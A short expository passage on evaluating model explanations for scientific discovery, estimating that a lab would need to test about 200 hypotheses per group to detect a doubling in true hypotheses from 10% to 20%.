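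For scientific discovery, the most relevant human experiment would be expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim include finding new facts among the results that researchers could measure at the first level of their evaluation scheme. Biologists could propose hypotheses with or without a model's explanations, and a laboratory could test how many were true. Suppose 10% were true without explanations and 20% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this doubling, the laboratory would have to test about 200 hypotheses from each group.
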